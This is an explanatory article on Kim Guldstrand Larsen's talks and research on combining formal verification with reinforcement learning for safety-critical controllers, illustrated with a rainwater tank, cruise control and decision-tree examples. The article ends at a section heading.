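# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's talks on verified and trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems

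## Larsen, UPPAAL and the problem of a controller that learns

Kim Guldstrand Larsen, a professor of computer science at Aalborg University in Denmark, argues that machine learning improves the software that controls cars, power grids and water systems, but does not by itself provide the guarantees such software needs when a failure can kill people. Since the 2010s he has used keynotes, invited talks and conference tracks to advocate computing mathematically what a controller may safely do, then letting it learn within those limits.

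In an undated keynote abstract on TU Graz's *Keynote Speakers* page, Larsen called the trustworthy use of machine learning in safety-critical systems "a Grand Challenge". He wrote that a domain expert or end-user should be able to understand a learned component's decisions, and that the field needs verification techniques "that can provide absolute guarantees of a learning-based component". He described his group's tool, UPPAAL Stratego, as combining reinforcement learning with symbolic synthesis to obtain "provably safe, near-optimal and explainable control strategies". He listed its applications so far as energy systems, autonomous driving, storm-water ponds and traffic control. The abstract presents absolute guarantees for learned components as a goal for the field and provable safety as what Stratego is designed to deliver, though the value of that safety depends on what is proved.

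### UPPAAL and two grants

Larsen's standing comes from UPPAAL, a tool for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Aalborg and Uppsala universities began developing it in 1995, and in 2013 CAV, the leading conference on computer-aided verification, gave its award to Larsen, Paul Pettersson and Wang Yi for this work. Users describe a system as a network of timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition may happen. UPPAAL computes which states the model can reach. It handles whole sets of clock values at once because time is continuous and the values can't be tried one by one. If no reachable state violates the property, the property holds for the model. In 1997 this kind of analysis exposed an error in a Bang & Olufsen protocol for messages between audio and video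 components.

This kind of checking assumes that somebody has already designed the controller. The CAV committee also credited the team with Uppaal-Tiga, a branch of the tool for synthesis. It computes a controller's strategy from a model and a specification, so the strategy satisfies the specification by construction.

Two grants brought learning into Larsen's work. CONFEST's *Kim G. Larsen*, a speaker biography from 2026, lists an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) in 2015 and a Villum Investigator grant in 2021. The ERC grant provided 2.5 million euro over five years for LASSO, a project on the learning, analysis, synthesis and optimisation of cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. In LASSO's *Highest Recognition for Danish Professor’s Quest for Better IT*, Larsen explained the plan using the example of a car. The brakes "absolutely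 have to work every time and on time", but an engineer can compromise on the radio. Model checking offers the assurance that the brakes need, while machine learning does as well as it can with the information available, which suits the radio. Larsen conceded that the models needed for model checking are "enormously complex and therefore difficult to create".

The brakes and radio in the example are separate components, so the two demands stay separate. The project's entry on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, gives a harder case, where optimising a system's performance must not hamper its crucial safety conditions, so one controller has to meet both demands. The later grant, 30 million kroner according to Villum Fonden's *S4OS* (2021), funds work on strategies that are optimal and guaranteed to be safe and secure.

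### A ten-litre tank

Suppose a rainwater tank holds 10 litres. At each step a controller, the component that chooses the system's next action, either drains 2 litres (or whatever is left, if less) or does nothing. Then rain adds 0, 1 or 2 litres. The safety property is that the tank never overflows. The system is safety-critical if an overflow could injure someone or do serious damage.

Whether an action is safe depends on its worst case. Idling can raise the tank by 2 litres, so with a limit of 10 it is safe only at level 8 or below. Draining removes up to 2 litres before the rain adds at most 2. A tank at level 2 or above therefore ends the step no higher than it began, and a tank at 0 or 1 ends at 2 at most, so draining is safe at every level. Idling at 8 may leave the tank at 10, which is acceptable only because draining is still safe at that level.

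| Level before the step | Highest level after idling | Highest level after draining | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 10 | 8 | idle or drain |
| 9 | 11 (overflow) | 9 | drain |
| 10 | 12 (overflow) | 10 | drain |

The last column is a strategy (a "policy" in machine-learning papers), a rule for which actions a controller may take in each state. Because this strategy allows every action judged safe and blocks the rest, it is also a shield. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), a master's thesis that Larsen co-supervised, describes how a shield works beside a learned controller, passing safe actions unchanged and correcting those that might be unsafe.

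Working out the table from the model and the safety property is a small example of synthesis. Synthesis fails when no safe strategy exists. If the pump could drain only 1 litre per step, for example, a long storm would raise the level by a litre each step whatever the controller did.

An engineer can model the same tank in several ways. If the engineer treats the rain as an opponent that can pick the worst amount every time, the model is a game. It becomes a timed game if clocks constrain the moves, for instance when the valve takes between three and five seconds to open. If each amount of rain has a probability of one third, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. If water flows continuously, following a differential equation, while a pump switches on and off, the model is a hybrid system. The table uses the game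 model, which ignores how likely heavy rain is, because an action only counts as safe if it works even in an unlikely downpour.

Probabilities matter once the controller should also use little electricity. Suppose each draining uses 1 unit. Draining at every step is safe and uses 1 unit per step. Rain brings 1 litre per step on average and a draining removes at most 2, so in the long run no safe strategy can average less than half a unit per step. Idling whenever the table permits achieves this minimum, because the pump then runs only at 9 or 10 litres and always removes the full 2. A strategy that averaged 0.51 units per step would be near-optimal, meaning that its expected electricity use is close to the lowest any safe strategy can achieve. A shield that allowed only draining would be just as safe as the table but would leave nothing to optimise.

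For a tank this small, arithmetic is enough to find the best strategy. For larger systems, Stratego uses reinforcement learning, which finds strategies by trial and error from rewards or costs. Without a shield, the learning algorithm is guided only by costs. A designer can add a penalty for each overflow, a practice known as reward engineering, but the penalty must be set correctly. With a penalty of 0.7 units, the lowest-cost strategy is to leave the pump off permanently, because a full tank overflows in two steps out of three, at an average cost of 0.47 units, compared with 0.5 for the safe strategy. A heavier penalty corrects this, but does not prove that the particular strategy produced by training is safe. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which Larsen co-authored, notes that reward engineering in general can encourage safe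 behaviour but cannot guarantee it.

### What a guarantee covers

The tank's table comes with an absolute guarantee, a proof that the model never violates the safety property. For many systems nobody can compute such a table, so engineers fall back on a statistical guarantee. They use many simulated runs to estimate, at a stated confidence, an upper limit on how often violations occur. If an engineer simulates a controller for 1,000 independent days and sees no overflow, the chance of an overflow on any one day is below 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the chance were higher, 1,000 days without an overflow would occur less than one time in twenty. This method is called statistical model checking, and Larsen has co-organised conference tracks on it. He and his fellow organisers wrote for AISoLA in 2024 that its answer "is correct up to some confidence". But the method avoids an exhaustive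 search of the system's states and is generally much faster than formal verification.

The two guarantees differ in strength, but both are about a model and apply to the real tank only if the model fits it. A cloudburst of 3 litres would make the table fail at once, even though the proof was sound, because the proof's premise would be false. Idling at 8 would then lead to 11, and so would draining at 10. André Platzer, a computer scientist who also combines formal methods with reinforcement learning, stated this condition in a talk abstract, *Safe reinforcement learning via formal methods* (2018). He wrote that verification gives a high degree of confidence in safe operation, "but only if reality matches the verified model", and that even the best models are incomplete.

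In slides for the MOVEP school on modelling and verification, Larsen (2022) described a safe controller as one that functions correctly "under stated conditions for a specified period of time". The announcement of his Villum grant, Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield* (2021), promised techniques "capable of offering absolute guarantees". In the same piece, Larsen was more careful about the systems themselves: "I am not saying that things will be 100 percent accurate". He hoped to get a long way towards that goal. The two statements are compatible if the guarantees apply to the model of a system and Larsen's caution applies to how the system behaves in the real world.

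Edward A. Lee, who studies cyber-physical systems at Berkeley, raised a more fundamental doubt in a keynote abstract on ISoLA's 2024 *Keynote Speakers* page, where he suggested that certainty and intelligence "may be fundamentally incompatible". One of his reasons is that under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, no data can change the probability of a hypothesis once someone has given it probability 1. The objection only partly applies to a shielded controller, because the certainty lies in the table and the learned strategy can keep changing within the limits the table sets. But the table also relies on the assumption that rain never exceeds 2 litres, and learning which action to prefer within the shield does not correct that assumption.

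### The talks, and his roles at ISoLA and AISoLA

The main record of Larsen's talks up to 2021 is his own list, Aalborg University's *Invited Talks*, which begins in January 2001. It gives events, dates and places but seldom titles, so it is better evidence of who invited him than of what he argued. Several entries for 2020 are marked as postponed, so an entry does not prove that a talk took place on the listed date. The venues show his turn towards learning. For 2017 he lists a Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning and formal methods, and the first workshop on Learning in Verification (LiVe), whose organisers confirm that he gave an invited talk. A second Dagstuhl seminar, "Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces", followed in March 2018.

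Larsen's keynote at the FM conference in Oxford in July 2018, *20 Years of “Real” Real-Time Model Checking*, covered the successes, failures and pitfalls of bringing UPPAAL into industry. The 2022 MOVEP slides add a third requirement to safety and optimality: the controller should be compact enough to fit the embedded hardware it runs on. The tank rule "drain at 9 or above" is an example of a compact strategy. The STAF conferences of 2023 scheduled a 75-minute keynote by Larsen, *Symbolic, Statistical and Randomized Engines in UPPAAL*, with a demonstration of UPPAAL 5.0. In 2024, Larsen gave an invited presentation at the GandALF symposium, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Optimal Cyber Physical Systems*. Aalborg University's publication list includes a 52-page tutorial from May 2026, which Larsen wrote with Marius Mikučionis, on model checking, performance analysis, synthesis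 and learning.

Two related symposia, ISoLA and AISoLA, recur in this record. ISoLA is about rigorous tools for specifying, verifying and testing systems. AISoLA, which started in 2023, brings computer scientists together with philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and others to discuss AI. Larsen listed himself as an invited speaker at ISoLA in 2018, under "Formal Methods in Industrial Practice", and in 2020, in a track on the automated verification of embedded control software. At AISoLA he has been an organiser and author. He is not on the keynote lists for 2024 and 2025 or on ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* page for 2026, which serves both symposia, and the only keynote paper in the 2023 proceedings is by Lee.

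In 2023 he organised the track "Verification meets Learning and Statistics" with Jan Křetínský, Nils Jansen and Bettina Könighofer. In their call on AISoLA's *Tracks* page, they justified combining the fields by saying that traditional methods often cope badly with uncertain data, partly known systems and extremely large systems. dblp's *1st AISoLA 2023* lists him as co-author of the chairs' welcome remarks and of the paper on shields for hybrid systems. In 2024 he organised the Statistical Model Checking track with Křetínský and Sudeep Kanav. researchr's *AISoLA 2024* lists him as co-author of that track's introduction and, with Manfred Jaeger, of a paper on reinforcement learning.

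The 2025 track, "30 Years of UPPAAL", was a celebration organised by Larsen, Pettersson and Wang Yi on Rhodes, according to the preface to the proceedings volume that contains Ahrendt, Aichernig and Havelund (2026), *AI Assisted Programming (AISoLA 2025 Track Introduction)*. In the call for papers, *Invitation to Submit*, Pettersson (2025) invited work on the tool's algorithms, industrial uses and teaching, and did not mention machine learning. In 2026 Larsen returned to ISoLA as one of four organisers of its Statistical Model Checking track, and ran no track at AISoLA. According to ISoLA's page, the track is meant to explore how statistical model checking, reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking can benefit one another.

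## Talks of the 2010s: compute what is safe, then learn what is best

In a keynote in Vienna in July 2016, Larsen (2016) presented UPPAAL Stratego as a tool for "Optimal & Safe Synthesis", with adaptive cruise control among the examples. The following March, in *Future Mobility & Machine Learning*, Larsen, Taankvist and colleagues (2017) split the cruise control problem into two questions, which the method must answer in order. They asked first how a car can avoid a crash whatever the car in front does, and then which of the safe ways of driving takes it furthest. Larsen (2019) gave the fullest account of the method from these years in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*, an invited paper for CONCUR, a conference on concurrency theory.

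### The four steps

The starting point is a stochastic timed game, in which the environment's moves have probabilities.

1. Stratego drops the probabilities. This leaves a two-player timed game in which the environment may make any move that was possible before, however unlikely.
2. UPPAAL Tiga, the synthesis branch, computes the most permissive safe strategy for this game. It allows every action after which the controller can still avoid a violation.
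3. Stratego applies this strategy to the original model, probabilities included, by removing the actions it forbids.
4. Reinforcement learning looks for the cheapest behaviour that remains.

For the ten-litre tank, step 1 discards the one-third probabilities of rain, step 2 produces the table of allowed actions, and step 4 finds that the pump should run only at 9 or 10 litres.

Optimising can't undo safety in this order, because the learned strategy chooses only among actions that the safe strategy allows. Tiga's proof therefore covers every run the learned strategy can produce. The proof holds even though the game drops the probabilities, because the game keeps every possible move. If the learning goes badly, the controller wastes time or fuel but stays safe in the model. The reverse order doesn't ensure safety, because a strategy optimised without the safety constraint may rely on actions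 that a safety check would forbid.

A worked example on the UPPAAL website illustrates the difference with numbers. A traveller must reach Sydney within 60 minutes and can go by bicycle, car or train. The bicycle always takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car is usually much faster, but one time in eleven it meets heavy traffic and may take up to 140 minutes. Trains are fairly quick but sometimes cancelled.

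| Strategy | Mean trip (minutes) | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 | about 97% of trips |
| Safe only | 33 | always |
| Fast only | 15.4 | about 94% of trips |
| Safe first, then fast | 22.4 | always |

The fast-only strategy takes the car and is late about one time in seventeen. The combined strategy tries the train and falls back on the bicycle if necessary. It is 7 minutes slower on average, but step 2 guarantees that it arrives on time. Simulation alone could only put its chance of arriving on time above 99 percent.

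### Two robots on one road

In October 2019, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, gave its participants a shared challenge. *Analysis of Autonomous Mobile Collectives in Complex Physical Environments* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and colleagues, 2020) describes a farm where robots plant, water, harvest and transport crops, and where four fields share one access road. The robots must not hit anything or anyone, and the farm should harvest as much of its crop as possible. In his seminar talk, Larsen modelled two robots on this farm as a timed game, then added random weather and differential equations for crop growth.

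Larsen's 2022 MOVEP slides, *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the queries and results. He divided the road into numbered segments. The safety query specifies a strategy that keeps the two robots from ever occupying the same segment in the range 2 to 13, whatever the environment does. The learning query then specifies the strategy that maximises the expected harvest over 1,000 time units, with the safe strategy as a constraint. The learner receives only part of the model's state, including the robots' positions and whether it is raining.

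Using 300 simulated runs of each strategy, Larsen estimated a harvest of about 339 (plus or minus 8) under the safe strategy alone and about 969 (plus or minus 14) after learning. Where the safe strategy allows several actions, the simulator chooses among them at random, so 339 is the yield of robots that avoid each other but otherwise act without a plan. Learning nearly tripled the harvest, but Larsen gave no upper limit that would show how close 969 is to the best achievable.

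The collision proof also covers less than the seminar's full challenge, which includes pedestrians, cars on public roads and robots that break down. The challenge has no central controller, whereas Larsen's strategy steers both robots together. The organisers had invited participants to model whichever parts interested them, so a narrower result was acceptable.

### Cruise control

In the cruise control study, which Larsen first published with Marius Mikučionis and Jakob Haahr Taankvist in 2015, the controller drives a car called Ego behind a car called Front. Once a second, each car chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking or accelerating changes its velocity by 2 metres per second every second. Both cars can drive forwards at up to 20 metres per second and backwards at up to 10. The gap between them must stay above 5 metres. If Ego chooses at random, the probability of a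 crash within 100 seconds is about 85 percent, according to UPPAAL.

The safe strategy has to allow for the worst case. If Ego is travelling at 20 metres per second and Front at 10, the worst case is that Front brakes at once and continues into reverse until it is reversing at full speed, which takes 10 seconds. Ego brakes at the same rate, so it stays 10 metres per second faster and closes the gap by 100 metres. It then needs 5 more seconds to match Front's reversing speed and closes another 25 metres. Ego is safe only if the initial gap is more than 130 metres.

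Safety alone does not make Ego useful, because the safe strategy lets it stand still or drive away backwards. Under that strategy, the average distance between the cars was 138 metres. Stratego then learned to minimise the distance accumulated over 100 seconds, choosing only among safe actions. This cut the average to 24 metres and kept the two cars' speeds within 4 metres per second of each other.

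In his 2022 slides, Larsen compared the safe, optimised strategy with one that Stratego had optimised without the safety constraint. Distance was the only quantity minimised, so a gap of 3 metres is better than one of 6, and the unconstrained car is not penalised for driving right up to Front. The constrained car also follows closely, but it leaves enough room to stay safe if Front brakes as hard as it can. Larsen put the word "Optimal" in quotation marks in both captions.

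The safety proof became stronger over time. One version of the model guaranteed a safe distance only at the moments when the cars choose their actions. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019), which Larsen co-wrote, used a version that also covers the time in between. For each one-second period, this version calculates lower and upper bounds on every continuous quantity, with a guaranteed margin for numerical error, and rounds them outwards to whole numbers. Tiga then solves the game for the bounds. If the lower bound on the distance stays above 5 metres, the distance itself also stays above 5 metres at every instant.

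This stronger guarantee made the driving more cautious. The accumulated distance under the learned strategy rose 42 percent, from 1,855 to 2,627. Both versions still assume that Front brakes by no more than 2 metres per second every second. Real cars can brake much harder, and the proof does not cover that case.

### When learning gets stuck

The fourth step has no comparable proof. In the CONCUR paper, Larsen acknowledged that Stratego's original learning method could get stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the strategy although a better one exists, and that it would not necessarily converge on the best strategy. *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019), which Larsen co-wrote, suggested that these problems arose because the method filtered its simulated runs before learning from them, which biased the sample towards optimistic outcomes.

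The paper introduced two replacements, Q-learning and M-learning. Speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so neither algorithm can store a cost estimate for every state. Each divides the states into regions and keeps one estimate per region and action. It starts with a single region, compares the costs on either side of possible dividing lines, and splits the region when the costs clearly differ.

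Q-learning updates its estimates directly from simulated steps:

new estimate = (1 − 1/n) × old estimate + 1/n × (cost of the step + lowest estimate in the next region)

Here n counts the visits to the region, up to a fixed ceiling. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the step costs 10, the lowest estimate in the next region is 30 and n is 2. The new estimate is then half of 50 plus half of 40 (10 + 30), which is 45. The experiments used a ceiling of 2, so the latest sample always counted for at least half and the influence of older samples shrank quickly.

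M-learning first builds a model of how often each action leads from one region to another and at what cost, then calculates the estimates from that model. It makes full use of old data, but adapts more slowly than Q-learning when the regions change because it has to relearn parts of its model.

The team repeated each experiment 50 times. In the hardest version of the bouncing-ball test that gave the paper its title, a piston has to keep three balls bouncing, and each hit adds to the cost. After 10,000 training runs, the median cost was 128 with Q-learning and 250 with M-learning, against 9,283 with the best of the older methods. The new algorithms did worse on a highway model with three cars, where the older methods had the lowest median cost, 6 against 8 for Q-learning and 14 for M-learning. The paper did not directly address the safety of the learned strategies, and in its highway model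 a crash was a cost to minimise rather than an outcome to rule out.

### How far from the optimum?

The regions also help show how far a strategy is from the best one, which can't be judged just by comparing it with an older algorithm. An action's consequences depend on the exact state within a region. Assuming the best case every time gives a lower bound on the best achievable expected cost, and assuming the worst case gives an upper bound.

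Jaeger and colleagues illustrated this with a clock that starts at 0 and has to pass 9. At each step the controller either resets the clock for free or pays 15 to leave it as it is. The clock then runs on to a random point between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit of time. Divide the values into 0 to 5, 5 to 9, and above 9. From the middle region, the luckiest outcome is to pay 15 and pass 9 almost at once, for a total of 15. From the lowest region, a reset has three possible results:

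- With probability 0.5 the clock stops in the lowest region again, at a cost of at least 0.
- With probability 0.4 it stops in the middle region, at a cost of at least 10, with at least 15 still to pay.
- With probability 0.1 it passes 9, at a cost of at least 18.

The lower bound L therefore satisfies L = 0.5L + 0.4 × 25 + 0.1 × 18, which gives L = 23.6. The unluckiest assumptions give an upper bound of 152. The best strategy the learning algorithms found costs about 48 and resets the clock whenever it shows 4.8 or less. That cost lies between the bounds, but they are too far apart to establish that it is near-optimal.

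Smaller regions narrow the range. The paper showed that the two bounds converge on the true optimum if the number of steps is limited and the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, 2020), which Larsen also co-authored, extended the analysis to the first steps of runs with no fixed end. It left convergence for the total cost of such runs as a conjecture and stated that the learning method provides "no hard guarantees" on how far its strategy is from the optimum.

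Their test case was a walker who must cover a distance of 1 before time 1, using slow steps that cost 1 and fast steps that cost 3. Some of the costs Stratego learned fell outside the proved bounds, so those estimates were certainly wrong. The learned choices differed most from the calculated ones in states the walker is unlikely to reach from its starting point, where the learner had few samples. Such errors matter little unless the walker can start anywhere.

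In December 2019, TU Graz (2019) announced a talk on Stratego's "guaranteed safe and near-optimal control strategies". The guarantee covers safety, while the evidence for near-optimality came mainly from experiments, because calculating the bounds requires a complete model and an optimisation problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. In 2022, Larsen still listed the convergence of Q-learning on partitioned models as ongoing research.

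### Making a strategy small without making it unsafe

Stratego outputs strategies as long lists of situations and the actions allowed in each. The cruise control strategy has 6 million configurations and takes up 4 MB, according to Larsen's 2022 slides. Ashok and colleagues, in the slides for their conference talk, called such strategies incomprehensible to humans and too big for microcontrollers. A controller can avoid storing a list by computing its strategy while the system runs, but Larsen warned that this may be too slow for cruise control, which has to respond within milliseconds.

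His group's answer was the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the distance at most 200 metres?", that leads to a leaf containing a set of actions. An engineer can export it as nested if-statements. But standard algorithms for learning trees allow small errors, and here an error could cause a crash. Suppose ten configurations reach the same leaf. Braking is safe in all ten, holding speed in eight and accelerating in one. The usual majority rule would allow the car to hold its speed, which is unsafe in two of the ten. Ashok and colleagues allow only the actions that are safe in every configuration in the leaf, so the car must brake.

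The same rule can shrink the tree further. If one leaf allows only braking and its neighbour allows braking or holding speed, the algorithm can merge them into a leaf that allows only braking, which is still safe but less permissive. An already optimised strategy has only one action per state, so pruning has no spare actions to remove. The team therefore prunes the tree for the safe strategy first, then lets Stratego learn among the actions that remain. A second setting stops the algorithm from splitting groups below a minimum size.

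| Cruise control tree | Nodes | Accumulated distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| Two rounds of pruning, minimum group 10 | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| Two rounds of pruning, minimum group 20 | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The last row shows that performance can drop sharply as the tree shrinks. Cutting another 118 nodes more than tripled the distance, although the car remained safe. In a model of two heated rooms, by contrast, a slightly smaller tree performed slightly better. The team suspected that having fewer actions to choose from made learning easier.

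In his 2022 slides, Larsen contrasts the 6 million configurations with a 65-line decision tree labelled safe. The paper's automatically produced cruise control trees are far larger, with at least 845 nodes. Its firmest result is a 2,713-node tree that reproduces the optimised strategy exactly, replacing a list of 5,931,154 entries, of which 304,752 involve a real decision. The authors reached 25 nodes only by designing the questions themselves from the physics of the cars. Their tree checks whether Ego could accelerate for one second and still avoid a crash if Front then braked as hard as possible. If not, it checks whether Ego could safely hold its speed. If neither is safe, Ego brakes.

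Larsen called neural networks attractive because they also save memory, but he warned in the CONCUR paper that they "may easily destroy the guarantee of safety". A network trained to imitate millions of decisions may get a few of them wrong, and a single forbidden action invalidates a proof that every run is safe. The pruned trees also differ from the original strategy, but only by leaving out safe actions.

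## From 2021: the case against learning without guarantees

Between May 2021 and September 2022, Larsen argued for guarantees to people outside his field in a university news story about his Villum grant, an online talk for DIREC (Denmark's digital research centre), a lecture in a series on the philosophy of AI, and a keynote to engineers in Graz. He still used the method from the 2010s, but now emphasized why learning should not control dangerous systems without that method.

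The DIREC talk was scheduled for 9 December 2021. According to Aarhus University's *Formal Verification and Machine Learning Joining Forces* (2021), Larsen would discuss the difficulty of implementing learning algorithms, argue that they converge, and show how to store strategies in a compact and understandable form.

The philosophy lecture, subtitled "A Grand Challenge for Computer Science", followed in Aachen on 11 May 2022, according to *Explainable and Verifiable Machine Learning* (2022), a calendar entry from c:o/re, a research centre at RWTH Aachen University. Markus Pantsar and Frederik Stjernfelt organised the series and wrote its programme, c:o/re's *Philosophy of AI_Optimist and Pessimist Views* (2022), in which they asked how intelligent current AI systems are and what a world that relies on them will be like. They chose the contrast between optimists and pessimists, and the programme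 does not describe Larsen or any other speaker as either.

Larsen gave the Graz keynote on 22 September 2022 at TU Graz's one-day *3rd Symposium on Dependable Internet of Things in Adverse Environments*. The only sentence c:o/re published about the content of his Aachen lecture appears almost word for word in the Graz abstract, so he probably gave the philosophers and the engineers much the same talk.

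### The argument

In the abstract on TU Graz's website, Larsen says that learning improves the adaptability, performance, efficiency and usability of products. But these products include self-driving cars and medical devices, where a failure can kill, and their learned components make decisions as well as interpret sensor data. He therefore calls for decisions that people can understand and for absolute guarantees.

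In Aalborg University's May 2021 announcement of the Villum grant, Larsen said that machine learning is "great for a wide range of systems", but that problems start when a system encounters a situation that was not in its training data. He gave the example of a Tesla that hits the side of the road because it does not recognise the objects around it. He added that such failures "clearly violate obvious safety requirements" that somebody might have identified in advance.

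The last point is the most important to the argument. Engineers know without data that a car should not hit a barrier and that a tank should not overflow. If they can state a requirement before training starts, they can build it into the controller instead of hoping that the controller learns it from examples.

The Tesla is an awkward example for Larsen's own method, though, because the car fails to detect the obstacle, whereas a shield takes the state of the world as given and determines which actions are safe in it. If the ten-litre tank stands at 9 and a faulty sensor reports 7, the table allows the pump to stay off. Another 2 litres of rain then cause an overflow, even though the shield worked as proved.

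In the Graz abstract, Larsen gives two examples of an absolute guarantee. The one relevant to this problem is a proof that a neural network is robust to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make the network misread it. For a camera image of a barrier, such a proof would show that no change below a certain size can make the network classify the barrier as something else. It would not cover images unlike the ones examined. A car would also need the other kind of guarantee, a proof that a component behaves correctly in the application that uses it, which is closer to what UPPAAL Stratego offers.

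According to its full title, the Villum project aims for strategies that are small and secure as well as safe and optimal, and methods that can handle large systems. The grant runs for six years from September 2021. Larsen planned to start with theory and models, turn the models into algorithms, and then build tools that engineers in different sectors could use. He also hoped for new techniques "that I do not even know today".

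### Why he does not want to replace learning

Larsen objects to using machine learning on its own. In 2022 he organised the track "Formal Methods Meet Machine Learning" at ISoLA with Axel Legay, Bernhard Steffen and Mariëlle Stoelinga. They wrote in their call for papers that the two fields look like opposites but need each other to solve some of their most pressing problems.

Machine learning needs explanations and proofs because its decisions affect more and more people. Formal methods can supply several kinds of explanation. An error trace shows step by step how a failure happens, a game strategy shows which actions or events lead to it, and a proof shows that it cannot happen. The organisers wanted equally strong explanations for learned models.

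The algorithms used in formal methods are precise but often too slow for large systems, while learning finds approximate answers quickly. The organisers wanted to use learning to speed up formal methods while controlling the uncertainty it introduces. They called that uncertainty "unacceptable for the highly safety critical domains" where engineers usually apply formal methods.

Stratego already divides the work this way, using exact methods for safety and learning to optimize cost. When a system is too large for the exact methods, the designer has to simplify the model or accept a weaker guarantee.

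### How far learning gets on its own

The alternative is to penalise unsafe actions heavily, train for a long time and test widely before release. This approach does not need a complete model, which Larsen himself has called enormously difficult to write, and it can learn from the real system, including behaviour that a model would have left out.

Reinforcement learning also works in practice where mistakes do little harm. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested it on the heating and cooling of a home. Learning cut energy use by 22 percent compared with the existing controller. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building, saved 20 percent. Learning needed less engineering work but left the occupants slightly less comfortable, and the model-based controller performed better once the researchers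 adjusted for comfort. One of their main difficulties was starting the learning controller safely, which would be a more serious problem in a car, where a poor first week could lead to a crash rather than cold rooms.

The ten-litre tank shows how even a heavy penalty can mislead. Suppose the tank is at 9 litres, draining costs 1 unit, an overflow costs 100, and 2 litres of rain fall with probability 0.001. Idling overflows the tank only if those 2 litres fall, so the expected penalty for this step is:

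0.001 × 100 = 0.1

Draining costs ten times as much. A learner that compares only the costs of this step will idle, even though the shield forbids it.

A defender of learning can fairly object that this learner is short-sighted. Idling at 9 mostly postpones the draining, because the pump has to remove the water eventually. An overflow from 9 spills 1 litre, which saves only half a unit of electricity against a penalty of 100. Over a long enough period, the strategy that minimizes electricity use plus penalties is therefore to drain at 9, as the shield requires. The penalty misleads a learner that looks only a step or two ahead or trains on short runs. In the last step of a run, idling does give a lower total, because the electricity for the postponed draining is never counted.

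Raising the penalty solves that problem too. If the probability of rain is 0.001, any penalty above 1,000 makes draining the better choice even in the last step, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 1-unit cost of draining. But the designer has to know the probability of rain to set the penalty. If it is 0.0001, the penalty must exceed 10,000.

A larger penalty also has no effect until the learner encounters the event that triggers it. If the learner idles at 9 litres 1,000 times, there is a 37 percent chance that 2 litres never fall. It has then seen no overflow, so its estimate for idling is the same whether the penalty is 100 or a million. More training reduces this risk but does not remove it. After 3,000 tries, the chance is still 5 percent.

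In constrained learning, the designer limits how often violations may occur instead of assigning them a penalty, which avoids having to compare overflows with electricity. But a limit of one overflow per 1,000 steps allows the controller to idle at 9 every time, provided that it always drains at 10. A limit of zero would rule that out, but the learner would have to identify which actions can never lead to an overflow. It cannot do that from samples and needs a bound on the rain. With that bound, an engineer can work out the shield directly. The shield must block idling at 9 because 9 + 2 = 11, which is more than 10.

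The rarity of overflows also makes wide testing difficult. To show at 95 percent confidence that a controller allows an overflow in fewer than one step in a million, engineers need about 3 million steps without one. At one step per hour, that would take about 340 years of rain. A simulator can run those steps quickly, but the result then depends on how it models rain, just as the shield's proof depends on its bound.

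Penalties, constraints and tests may well produce a controller that never lets the tank overflow, but they do not prove that it cannot, and Larsen asks for that proof. His approach also has a drawback. If 3-litre cloudbursts do happen, a learner that trains on the real tank can discover them, while the shield keeps permitting actions that they make unsafe. However, the learner discovers them by letting the tank overflow, which is tolerable for a garden tank but not for a dam.

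### Can a decision tree explain a decision?

Larsen's other requirement is that people can understand what a controller does. His most concrete way of meeting it is the compact decision trees from his group's earlier work. They have an advantage over explanations that engineers add to a neural network afterwards, because the tree is the controller and so can't misrepresent what the controller will do.

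That helps the domain expert. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning*, called interpretability crucial for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting. An engineer who reads "drain at 9 or above" can check the threshold against the pump's capacity and the heaviest expected rain, and might notice if somebody typed 9 where 8 was needed.

An end-user may also want to know the reason for a rule. If a resident hears the pump running on a dry night and asks why, the tree shows only that the level is 9. It doesn't show that 2 litres of rain in the next step would make the tank overflow, so the resident can read the rule but can't tell whether 9 is a sensible limit or an arbitrary one.

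The synthesis had to find the missing reason. The sequence "idle at 9, 2 litres fall, the tank overflows" is a losing play in the game between the controller and the rain, and it is the kind of explanation that the ISoLA organisers listed. A tool could show it next to the rule. The small cruise control tree that Larsen's co-authors designed by hand comes close to showing such a reason, because it directly tests whether the car could still avoid a crash if the car in front braked as hard as possible.

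It is harder to explain why a controller chooses one safe action over another. A losing play can't explain why the pump idles at 5 litres, because draining would be just as safe. The learner chooses idling because its estimated cost is lower, and in a larger system that estimate summarizes thousands of simulated runs. A heating controller might warm a bathroom at four in the morning because electricity will be expensive at seven. A decision tree that splits on the hour and the water temperature would reproduce this choice without showing that the later electricity price was the reason for it.

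Whether any of this counts as an explanation also depends on who receives it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), which draws on work from sociology, philosophy and computer science, makes this point in its title and notes that explainability research still lacks a universal foundation. Larsen's phrase "a domain expert or end-user" covers two audiences with different needs, and counting a tree's nodes doesn't show whether it meets either audience's needs. A better test would be whether people can predict what the controller will do in new situations and spot a wrong decision.

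### Heating, ponds and traffic lights

Of the applications that Larsen listed in Graz, heating has the most detailed figures.

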